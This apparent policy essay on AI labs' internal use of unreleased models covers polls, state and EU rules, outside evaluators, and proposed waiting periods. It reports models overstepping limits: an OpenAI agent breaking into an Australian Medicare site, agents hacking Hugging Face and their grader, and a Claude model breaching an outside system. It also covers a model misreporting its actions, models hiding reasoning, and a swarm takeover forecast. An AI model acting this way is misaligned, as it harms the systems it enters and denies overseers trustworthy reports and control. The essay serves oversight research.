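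Polls from the autumn mostly measured people's feelings about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought so in October. These people probably believe that AI is advancing, but they may have little idea what it can do, since someone can think AI is moving too fast because of fake videos or a new data centre nearby.

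Politics also affects the answers. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. All three groups could buy the same models, so access can't easily explain the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

A pollster could test what people know by asking whether AI can do a particular thing today, then comparing their answers with the facts. On 21 November, the day after the Riemann proof came out, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI will be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. This came close to such a test, but the question was about the future.

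### Would access change people's minds?

In *AI 2027*, most academics, politicians, officials and journalists still underestimate how fast AI is improving in May 2027, because very few people have access to OpenBrain's newest models and because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. Patel similarly argues that releasing the best models would alert the public and governments to the pace of AI progress.

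The events of the story suggest the second reason is stronger. White House officials know about the models all along, yet in August they still find superintelligence hard to take seriously. When Agent-3-mini goes on sale in July, anyone can try it, and sceptics respond by listing the things it can't do. The public backlash comes in October, after a newspaper article about a model that almost nobody has used.

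Autumn 2026 is also evidence against the claim about access, at least in its simplest form. People who couldn't use the unreleased models still heard that these models had solved famous problems or broken into other companies' systems. If real labs keep advertising their best internal models, people without access will know more about them than people in the story do.

But people could easily misjudge AI's pace from those headlines. The proofs were about mathematics and were little evidence of how fast a lab's own research was going. Headlines can also make people overestimate a model, as the phrase "far more powerful" may have done. Even people with full access overestimate models, as Anthropic's staff may have done when they said the best internal model made them 12 times faster.

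So access probably matters less for knowing that AI is improving quickly than for knowing what it is good and bad at. The polls don't show how much access matters, because none of them compares the same people before and after a release. Anthropic could create a natural test by selling its November model, or one as good, in early 2027. By then, people would have been reading about the proofs for weeks. If their estimates of what AI can do rise sharply once they can try it, *AI 2027* is right about access. If their estimates barely change, the bigger obstacle is probably that it all sounds like science fiction.

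## What do governments know about unreleased models?

Governments can learn things about a model that the public can't, because they can require labs to file confidential reports and have their own experts test a model before its release. But legislators wrote most AI rules with products in mind, so a lab's duties often begin only when it offers the model to someone else.

### Why most rules begin at release

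A launch is a convenient time for a regulator to step in because it has a date, the company announces it, and most of the harm from ordinary software happens when customers use it. Few governments have had a reason to ask a software company about a program that only its own engineers run.

A frontier model can cause harm before it is released. It might break into another organisation's computers during a test, or plant faults in the next model while helping to build it. A thief might also copy its weights. Rules that apply only from release leave the lab to handle these risks alone, and they never cover a model the lab doesn't release.

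Stix and colleagues looked for precedents and found that regulators of other dangerous products step in earlier. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal health department before it may possess the Ebola virus, and it must submit plans for security, safety and accidents. A company needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency to test a new pesticide before selling it. The rules for new chemicals are looser. A manufacturer can do research on small quantities without applying to the agency, as long as it assesses the health risks and warns everyone who might come into contact with the substance, including its own staff.

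The chemical rules may be the best guide for internal deployment because they let a company experiment freely until the scale grows. Similar rules for AI would let a few engineers try out a new model freely, but would apply by the time thousands of copies were doing a lab's research day and night.

### What Apollo proposed

Stix wrote the report mostly with people who work at Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception. The report came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, and describes a similar danger. Internal models may run without the safeguards a lab adds for customers, and they may have access to the lab's code, its chips and even their own weights. The lab also gives them its most sensitive work, especially AI research.

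Stix and colleagues worry that an unreleased model with hidden goals could sabotage its successors, or that a few executives could use a secret lead in AI to gain power over elected governments. Outsiders watching for new data centres might get no warning of either.

They also reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills to check whether existing law already covered internal use. They found that many define "deploy" simply as using an AI system, and that some explicitly mention "internal use". On this reading, a lab that gives a model to its own staff has deployed it.

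A broad definition does little to inform governments about a model's capabilities if the law's duties concern something else. Most of the American texts were bills that had not passed, and many dealt with discrimination. In one of the report's examples, a Washington State bill might have applied to a lab whose AI assigned tasks unfairly to its engineers. The state would not have learned from this whether the AI could break into a bank. Stix and colleagues also do not urge regulators to interpret the laws this broadly.

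Their recommendations are mostly for companies. A lab would test each model for hidden goals before its staff could use it, and record who may use it and for what. An internal team would run the tests and report to an independent board, which would decide whether to deploy the model. The lab would share the results with selected officials and prepare emergency plans with governments, which could offer energy and better security in return.

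This plan relies heavily on goodwill, since the company would write the rules and appoint the board. Stix and colleagues suggest that officials could sit on the board once models become a matter of national security. Labs have adopted parts of the plan anyway. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving it to staff, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models before internal deployment.

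### What the law requires

California has made some of this compulsory. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Charnock and colleagues note that the framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a frontier model extensively in-house. Every three months, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use.

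The law does not specify what a lab has to disclose about its internal models, so a lab could report in its summary that the risk is low without explaining how far its best internal model is ahead of the one it sells. The lab can also propose a different reporting schedule.

The definition of a frontier model may leave a bigger gap. SB 53 applies the term to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later rounds of training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so some very capable models may fall outside the rules on internal use. Anthropic publishes risk reports anyway.

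New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements, including confidential quarterly summaries on internal use.

Europe's rules apply to internal use less directly. The EU AI Act covers a company that places a model on the European market or puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying the system for its own use. Stix and colleagues think "into service" covers internal deployment. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* mentions a later memo with the arguments for including internal deployment, and possible exceptions and objections.

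The objections look serious. The EU AI Act's definition of "putting into service" mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a launch, and a lab that used a model for AI research would surely claim this exemption. A lab in California could add that it wasn't using the model in Europe.

The Act's voluntary code of practice is more specific. A lab that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before selling it in Europe. Charnock and colleagues quote the code as requiring the report to describe how the lab has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and oversee other models. The AI Office can therefore learn a good deal about internal use, but usually only after the lab has decided to sell the model.

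The American and British testing institutes rely on voluntary agreements. In 2024, the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that it said would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements could give officials several weeks' notice of a launch, but they don't clearly cover a model with no launch planned. Both companies have also let American and British testers attack unpublished versions of their safeguards, and used the flaws the testers found to improve the safeguards.

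| Rule | Does it cover internal use? | What the lab reports, and to whom | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, above the training threshold | Risk summaries and serious incidents, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The company's framework |
| RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Risk summaries and serious incidents, to New York State | Every three months for summaries | The company's framework |
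| EU AI Act and code | Yes for models it sells in Europe, disputed for the rest | A model report and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Before release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries at most |
| Agreements with the US and UK institutes | Only as far as each agreement allows | Access for testing | Usually before release | Whatever the institute or lab publishes |

### What a useful report would contain

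Because the laws leave the contents largely unspecified, Charnock and colleagues listed what labs should disclose about internal models. They sort the items into four categories and consider why a lab might object to each.

| Category | Examples of what a lab would disclose | Why it might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research | Competitors might speed up if they saw a lead |
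| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how long they work without human direction | It could reveal valuable methods or cause bad publicity |
| Safety mitigations | How the lab monitors its models, and how well the monitoring survives attacks | Attackers, or the models themselves, could exploit the details |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the lab bans, and how it responds to incidents | It could expose weak procedures |

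If a lab will disclose only a few things, Charnock and colleagues would first ask what protections its internal models have and how they differ from its public ones. They would also ask which worrying behaviours the lab watches for and how much of the code that trains new models is reviewed by a human expert.

The first of these would have been the most useful in *AI 2027*. If an official had learned in March 2027 that OpenBrain's internal model programmed better than any human while customers still had a version of Agent-1, the official would have understood the situation without seeing any trade secrets.

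Charnock and colleagues propose that labs give the public a summary and give regulators and trusted evaluators the details. Labs would report after any significant change in how they use their models, and at least every 90 days. Reporting after each significant change matters more when research is moving fast. OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-3 in about two months, so a lab that reported only every 90 days could leave out a whole generation of models. Even a prompt report may come too late for officials to act, which is one argument for the proposed waiting periods before a model helps build its successor.

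A lab could also file a misleading report. Charnock and colleagues think labs have little incentive to do this, because regulators can hold their written statements against them. This seems too optimistic for a lab that wants to hide a large lead. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while OpenBrain's projected revenue for 2027 is $140 billion. Letting outsiders inspect labs directly is a stronger safeguard. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

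### What an outside evaluator can establish

In October 2026, METR reviewed the claim in Anthropic's August risk report that its models had a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR worked only from the internal version of the report and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

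They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They considered the evidence about the models' goals "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

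Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion and tell that the public version was too reassuring. Because they were working from a document, they couldn't check its facts or whether Anthropic had overlooked something. They also weren't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk, which matters because Anthropic's models keep improving and their limited ability won't keep the risk low for long.

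Evaluators now get more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic was working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

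Greater access did not give readers more of the evidence. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment of research speed, though METR kept the right to say that the assessment had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. An official reading the published version would learn METR's conclusion and how much to trust it, but would have to ask Anthropic for much of the evidence.

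Evaluators can also test internal models themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A government would want this kind of check on a withheld model. METR could do it without waiting for a launch, but only because the companies agreed to take part.

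Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. They publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Access alone won't solve this problem, because a government that required audits would still have to decide what the auditors should measure.

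### Early notice and late notice

US officials have had early notice of some powerful models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with the US government. It didn't say when the talks began, but if they started after staff got the model, officials learned of it at most six weeks before the public did. In August OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it was delaying Astra. In both cases the company decided what to tell officials and when.

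British officials learned about one danger by testing a model themselves, without waiting for its developer to tell them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its usual safeguards. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online, which the institute itself reported on 4 August.

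The August risk report also disclosed a model that officials could not have found by watching product launches. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had an unreleased model called Model 2 that it did not plan to ship. In mid-July it was Anthropic's most capable model, though only slightly better overall than Mythos 5. It is the clearest known case of a leading lab keeping a frontier model that it didn't intend to sell. The public could read about it on 14 August, a month after the date the report covers.

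Australia learned of a breach of its own systems much later. The breach involved an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model, a danger that Stix and colleagues had described the year before. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then hacked into a website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

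OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a government inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

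*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported the government's anger at OpenAI. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said Sam Altman didn't mention the breach when they met earlier in September.

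The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach after about 92 days. OpenAI apparently didn't notice it for the first 54 days, then took 29 more to send the email. The Australian government took another nine to tell the prime minister's office. If a rule like California's had required OpenAI to report the breach within 15 days of discovering it, Australia would have heard only two weeks earlier.

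SB 53 probably wouldn't have applied, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that cause death or injury, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of a catastrophe. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California, not Australia.

Anthropic took even longer to notice one of its own incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents in July but missed this one. It found the incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A legal deadline that starts when the lab discovers an incident would not shorten delays like this one,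 so a government would also have to require labs to monitor their internal models closely.

### How much would officials know in *AI 2027*?

In *AI 2027*, about 50 US officials know about Agent-2, nearly all of them in the executive branch, while Britain and the EU are left out. Real events in August 2026 were somewhat similar. OpenAI voluntarily told Washington about Astra, and by mid-August it knew about the Medicare breach but had not told Australia.

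Today's state laws make it less likely that only the federal government would know. If SB 53 covered OpenBrain, the company would have to send California three quarterly summaries about internal use in 2027 before the October leak. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 would surely count as extensive use, so California's officials would know that the company was relying on a powerful internal model, even if they knew little about what it could do.

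This protection is fragile. The summaries are confidential, OpenBrain could write them vaguely, and in the story an administration on good terms with the company can override state laws. Congress could also remain uninformed, since SB 53 doesn't require California to share the summaries.

California's SB 53 would also protect some of OpenBrain's employees if they reported catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. A worried employee in California could go to the attorney general well before the October leak and have some protection against dismissal. The law would not protect someone who went to a newspaper, as the whistleblower in the story does.

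Neither state law requires a company to tell allied governments, such as Britain's or Australia's, about a new internal model. Britain's institute can test only what labs agree to share, so a real lab could still use OpenBrain's tactic of defining deployment as external deployment if its agreement had the same wording.

The EU would be better placed to learn about OpenBrain's models from July, when OpenBrain starts selling Agent-3-mini. If OpenBrain had signed the code and wanted to sell the model in Europe, it would first have to send the AI Office a report on the model. The report might reveal that a larger Agent-3 existed, since OpenBrain made the small model from it. But the AI Office could still know nothing about Agent-2 in the spring or Agent-4 in September.

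Australia's government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The government could require foreign labs to report promptly when one of their models breaks into an Australian system. It would be much harder to make a Californian company report a model that has done nothing in Australia and isn't for sale there.

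## Should a model be released before it helps build its successor?

The laws in force in December 2026 make some labs report on their internal models, but leave them free to sell or withhold their best one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds its best model and uses it for research. A ban on releasing dangerous models would force a company like OpenBrain to keep such a model internal, while a ban on using unreleased models for research would make OpenBrain's approach illegal.

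### Reasons to keep a strong model in-house

The clearest reason to delay a release is the risk of misuse. A lab can vet a few thousand employees but not millions of customers, and a single customer who gets past the safeguards could do enormous harm that withdrawing the model wouldn't undo. OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking skills, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while thousands of the software flaws it had found were still open to attack. The risk of misuse usually justifies only a delay, because the argument weakens once the safeguards work and software makers have fixed the flaws.

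Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A competitor that trains on a model's answers can copy its abilities without the first lab's filters and monitoring. A careless competitor might use the copy for its own research or let anyone download it.

The risk of theft is a weaker reason to withhold a model, because the weights are on the lab's servers whether or not it sells the model. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2, which OpenBrain never released. Selling a model may add some risk if the lab has to put copies on cloud companies' machines. Hiding a model's existence may keep some thieves from looking for it, but good security protects the weights better.

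Some of the fears inside the labs don't really justify secrecy either. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", but if so, they will trick the lab's own staff first.

### Dangers inside the lab

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised labs for concentrating their safety tests just before launch. By the time a lab tests a powerful model for launch, a thief could already have stolen the weights, an employee could have misused the model, or the model could have sabotaged the lab's research. Testing just before launch suits products like cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them.

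OpenAI provided an example in 2026. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models behind the Hugging Face incident were taking part in internal hacking tests, with safeguards reduced so that the company could see their full capabilities. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes the agents sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Even without that forecast, the incident supports METR's argument, because keeping the models off the market did not protect Hugging Face.

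METR wanted labs to test such models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, improve security, publish how they make safety decisions and protect whistleblowers. It didn't conclude that labs should release the models, and a lab could take all of these steps without ever selling its best one.

METR also argued that society probably wouldn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI. Labs already use their own models heavily. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked investor letter with an estimate that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026.

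Releasing the best models would spread some of this power, because other companies could use them and voters could see what the models do. But the lab would still have more chips than almost anyone else. Patel would also accept released models that refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, the work that gives OpenBrain its power in *AI 2027*.

### Is a model that is unsafe for the public also unsafe for research?

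Patel thinks a model should be released before it helps build its successor. He compares a lab that withholds a model but uses it for research to someone who decides a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. A model that helps build its successor could pass its faults on to a more capable system. On this view, before a model builds its successor, the lab must solve at least the problems it would have to solve before releasing the model.

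We can test this by listing the main problems and asking when a lab needs to solve them.

| Problem | Before public release? | Before the model builds its successor? |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers want help with weapons or cyberattacks | Yes | No, though staff could misuse it too |
| Competitors distil the model | Yes, if the lab wants to stop copying | No |
| The model misleads the people it works for | Yes | Yes |
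| The model breaks out of its sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies the weights | Yes | Yes |
| The model plants faults in later models | Only if customers use it to build them | Yes |

Patel is right about the problems that come from the model's own behaviour, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's misreporting of its actions.

But customers and competitors cause problems mostly once a model is released, so the problems of release aren't a subset of the problems of internal use. Even a perfectly honest model that follows instructions well would help a stranger design a weapon if asked.

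As an example, Patel argues that if monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a swarm of agents poisoning the training data. Whether that follows depends on why they failed. If a customer disguised the request as ordinary chemistry, the failure would reveal little about whether the monitors could spot an agent changing files it had no reason to touch. If the model hid its reasoning, as Mills's sources said some internal models do, the lab should worry about both bioweapons and poisoned training data.

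A lab can also control its own use of a model more tightly than its customers' use. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has got online. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Such limits would be much harder to impose on thousands of businesses that connect a model to their own systems. The limits help less against subtle sabotage of the next model, because that can happen entirely inside the lab.

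AdamYedidia supports releasing models first because a lab should take the smaller risk before the larger one, but doubts that a trouble-free release would be good evidence that a model can safely help build its successor. Customers would mostly use it for other work. If the released version refused to do frontier AI research, as Patel suggests it might, the release would not test it on that work at all.

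### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a possible law for frontier labs. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen this wait substantially.

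Amodei's reason is that labs have used AI to improve AI for years, mostly for routine work such as writing code to filter data, but he thinks it would be dangerous for a model to build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He wants a rule that draws a line somewhere between the two. During the wait, the lab could study, test and sell the new model while its researchers kept using the previous one.

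Research would continue during the waiting period, which limits how much the wait would delay superintelligence. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The delay is about four months rather than two because the wait applies to each new model in turn. Amodei had written in September that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two", and Gould and Bostock point out that his plan falls well short of that.

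Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives similar estimates. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland's estimates and Gould and Bostock's both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

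Anthropic is already trying a much shorter wait of 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that even if catastrophe were six Claude generations away, and research stopped during each wait, the delays would total only 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate 37 days, allowing for research to continue. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

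The start date may be the hardest part to enforce. Anthropic's 14-day period begins after training, but its staff widely used Mythos Preview before it was finished. OpenBrain never finishes training Agent-2. A lab could comply with a badly written rule by always calling its best model unfinished.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a solution. During training, the lab would regularly save a version of the model and send an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Nobody could use that version for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days later. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. If OpenBrain updated Agent-2 every day under a 60-day rule, its researchers would always be using the version from 60 days earlier.

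A lab might also split a large improvement into several small ones, each too minor to count as a "much stronger" model. annawang would prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one to complete its wait, so that small gains add up. Other loopholes are harder to close. For example, an engineer could use the new model to speed up software that serves customers, then reuse that software for training. Evaluators inside the lab would need to see what the model was doing as well as when the lab had made it.

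A waiting period alone would let a lab keep its best model for itself once the wait was over. But Amodei also thinks governments should be able to block both the release and the internal use of a model when the risk to the public is unacceptable. If officials could block only releases, they might create the situation in *AI 2027* by keeping a dangerous model off the market while the lab used it for research.

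### Patel's release rule

Patel supports Amodei's wait but would start it only when the public gets the model. A lab couldn't use a model to build its successor until at least 90 days after releasing it to customers. The lab could take as long as it liked to add safeguards before release, and it wouldn't have to release every model it trained, but it couldn't use unreleased models in its research on new ones.

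The two rules give very different results for Claude Mythos Preview. A wait of 60 to 90 days from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first got the model, would have ended between late April and late May. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could never have used Mythos Preview to build a successor, because it never sold the model to the public. Anthropic could have used the newer Mythos 5 from 7 September, 90 days after releasing Fable 5, since Patel would count Fable as a release of Mythos.

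The rule would also have changed which models Anthropic's researchers used this autumn. In late November, the newest model that had been on sale for 90 days was Fable 5.1, which scored nearly 12 points lower than Anthropic's best internal model. This gap probably overstates the loss, because Anthropic might not have built such a strong internal model by then without the newer models' help.

Eight days before Patel, Jacob Brinton proposed a simpler rule in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*. Labs could use a model for internal research only from the day they released it to the public. Using METR's data, Brinton estimated that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. The rule would therefore have left its researchers with weaker models, by about the difference between Fable 5 and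 Fable 5.1. Brinton doesn't think the rule would slow AI development enough by itself.

Patel's rule gives labs a much stronger reason to release their models, which is its main benefit and main danger. A lab desperate to use a model for research might launch it before the safeguards were ready. Patel expects labs to take the time they need, but he also thinks they are racing each other. His rule would therefore need a separate check on whether a model was safe to sell.

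It could also help foreign competitors that didn't have to wait, since they could distil the model and remove any refusal to do AI research. If making a good copy took four months, an American lab's 90-day wait would end before the copy was ready, but a much longer wait might let the competitor start using the copy before the lab could use the original.

A lab could technically comply with this rule by releasing a model that almost nobody uses. It might charge $10,000 a question, limit customers to a few questions a month, or launch only in one small country. It might also sell a weak distilled version under the same name. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the lab to serve customers the same weights it uses internally and set a minimum amount of real use. It would also need a provision for labs that withdraw the model partway through the 90 days.

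### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI's rules set no fixed waiting period, but the company now reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still working towards that goal.

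Separate reviews make sense because internal use and release raise different problems, but a model can pass the first review and fail the second. OpenAI could then keep using it in research for as long as it wanted, which Patel would forbid.

OpenAI also has the final say. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. The reviews could become a formality if leaders always approved the models they wanted. OpenAI could also delay the first review by describing hundreds of engineers' daily use of a model as "research". OpenAI has shown it will cancel a launch, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders have less evidence about whether it would deny its own researchers a useful model.

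Outside assessors could learn about models that a lab withholds. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. How much the public learns about models that OpenAI decides not to sell will depend on what the assessors can publish.

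### Selling part of a model's abilities

Some of Mills's sources favour narrow products. A chemist, for example, might describe a material and get back a recipe for making it, but be unable to ask the model anything else. This would make misuse and distillation harder, because the lab could restrict both the questions and the answers.

Releasing only a limited product would do nothing about misbehaviour inside the lab. The lab could still use the full model to build the next one, and it could also claim that the public already had access to its best AI. If Patel's rule counted such a product as a release, a lab could start the 90-day clock by selling a very good chemistry tool.

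The table compares how each proposal would work if labs followed its intent.

| Proposal | Release lag | Capability gap | What outsiders would learn | Could a lab build new models with one it never releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait | Might shorten, since the lab could sell the model while waiting | Would grow more slowly | More, if evaluators could publish | Yes, after the wait |
| Patel's rule | Would shorten for models the lab wanted for research | Would shrink, except for models still awaiting release | Much more, since anyone could try the model | No |
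| OpenAI's reviews | Could lengthen if a model failed the release review | Could widen for the same reason | Whatever OpenAI and its assessors published | Yes |
| Narrow products | Would never end for the full model | Would stay wide, especially in AI research | How well the model did a few jobs | Yes |

In *AI 2027*, a 60 to 90-day wait would have left OpenBrain's researchers using Agent-1 until March or April 2027, but OpenBrain could still have kept Agent-2 secret. Patel's rule would have required OpenBrain to put Agent-2 on sale first, and even with a launch on 1 January, OpenBrain could not have used the model in its research until April.
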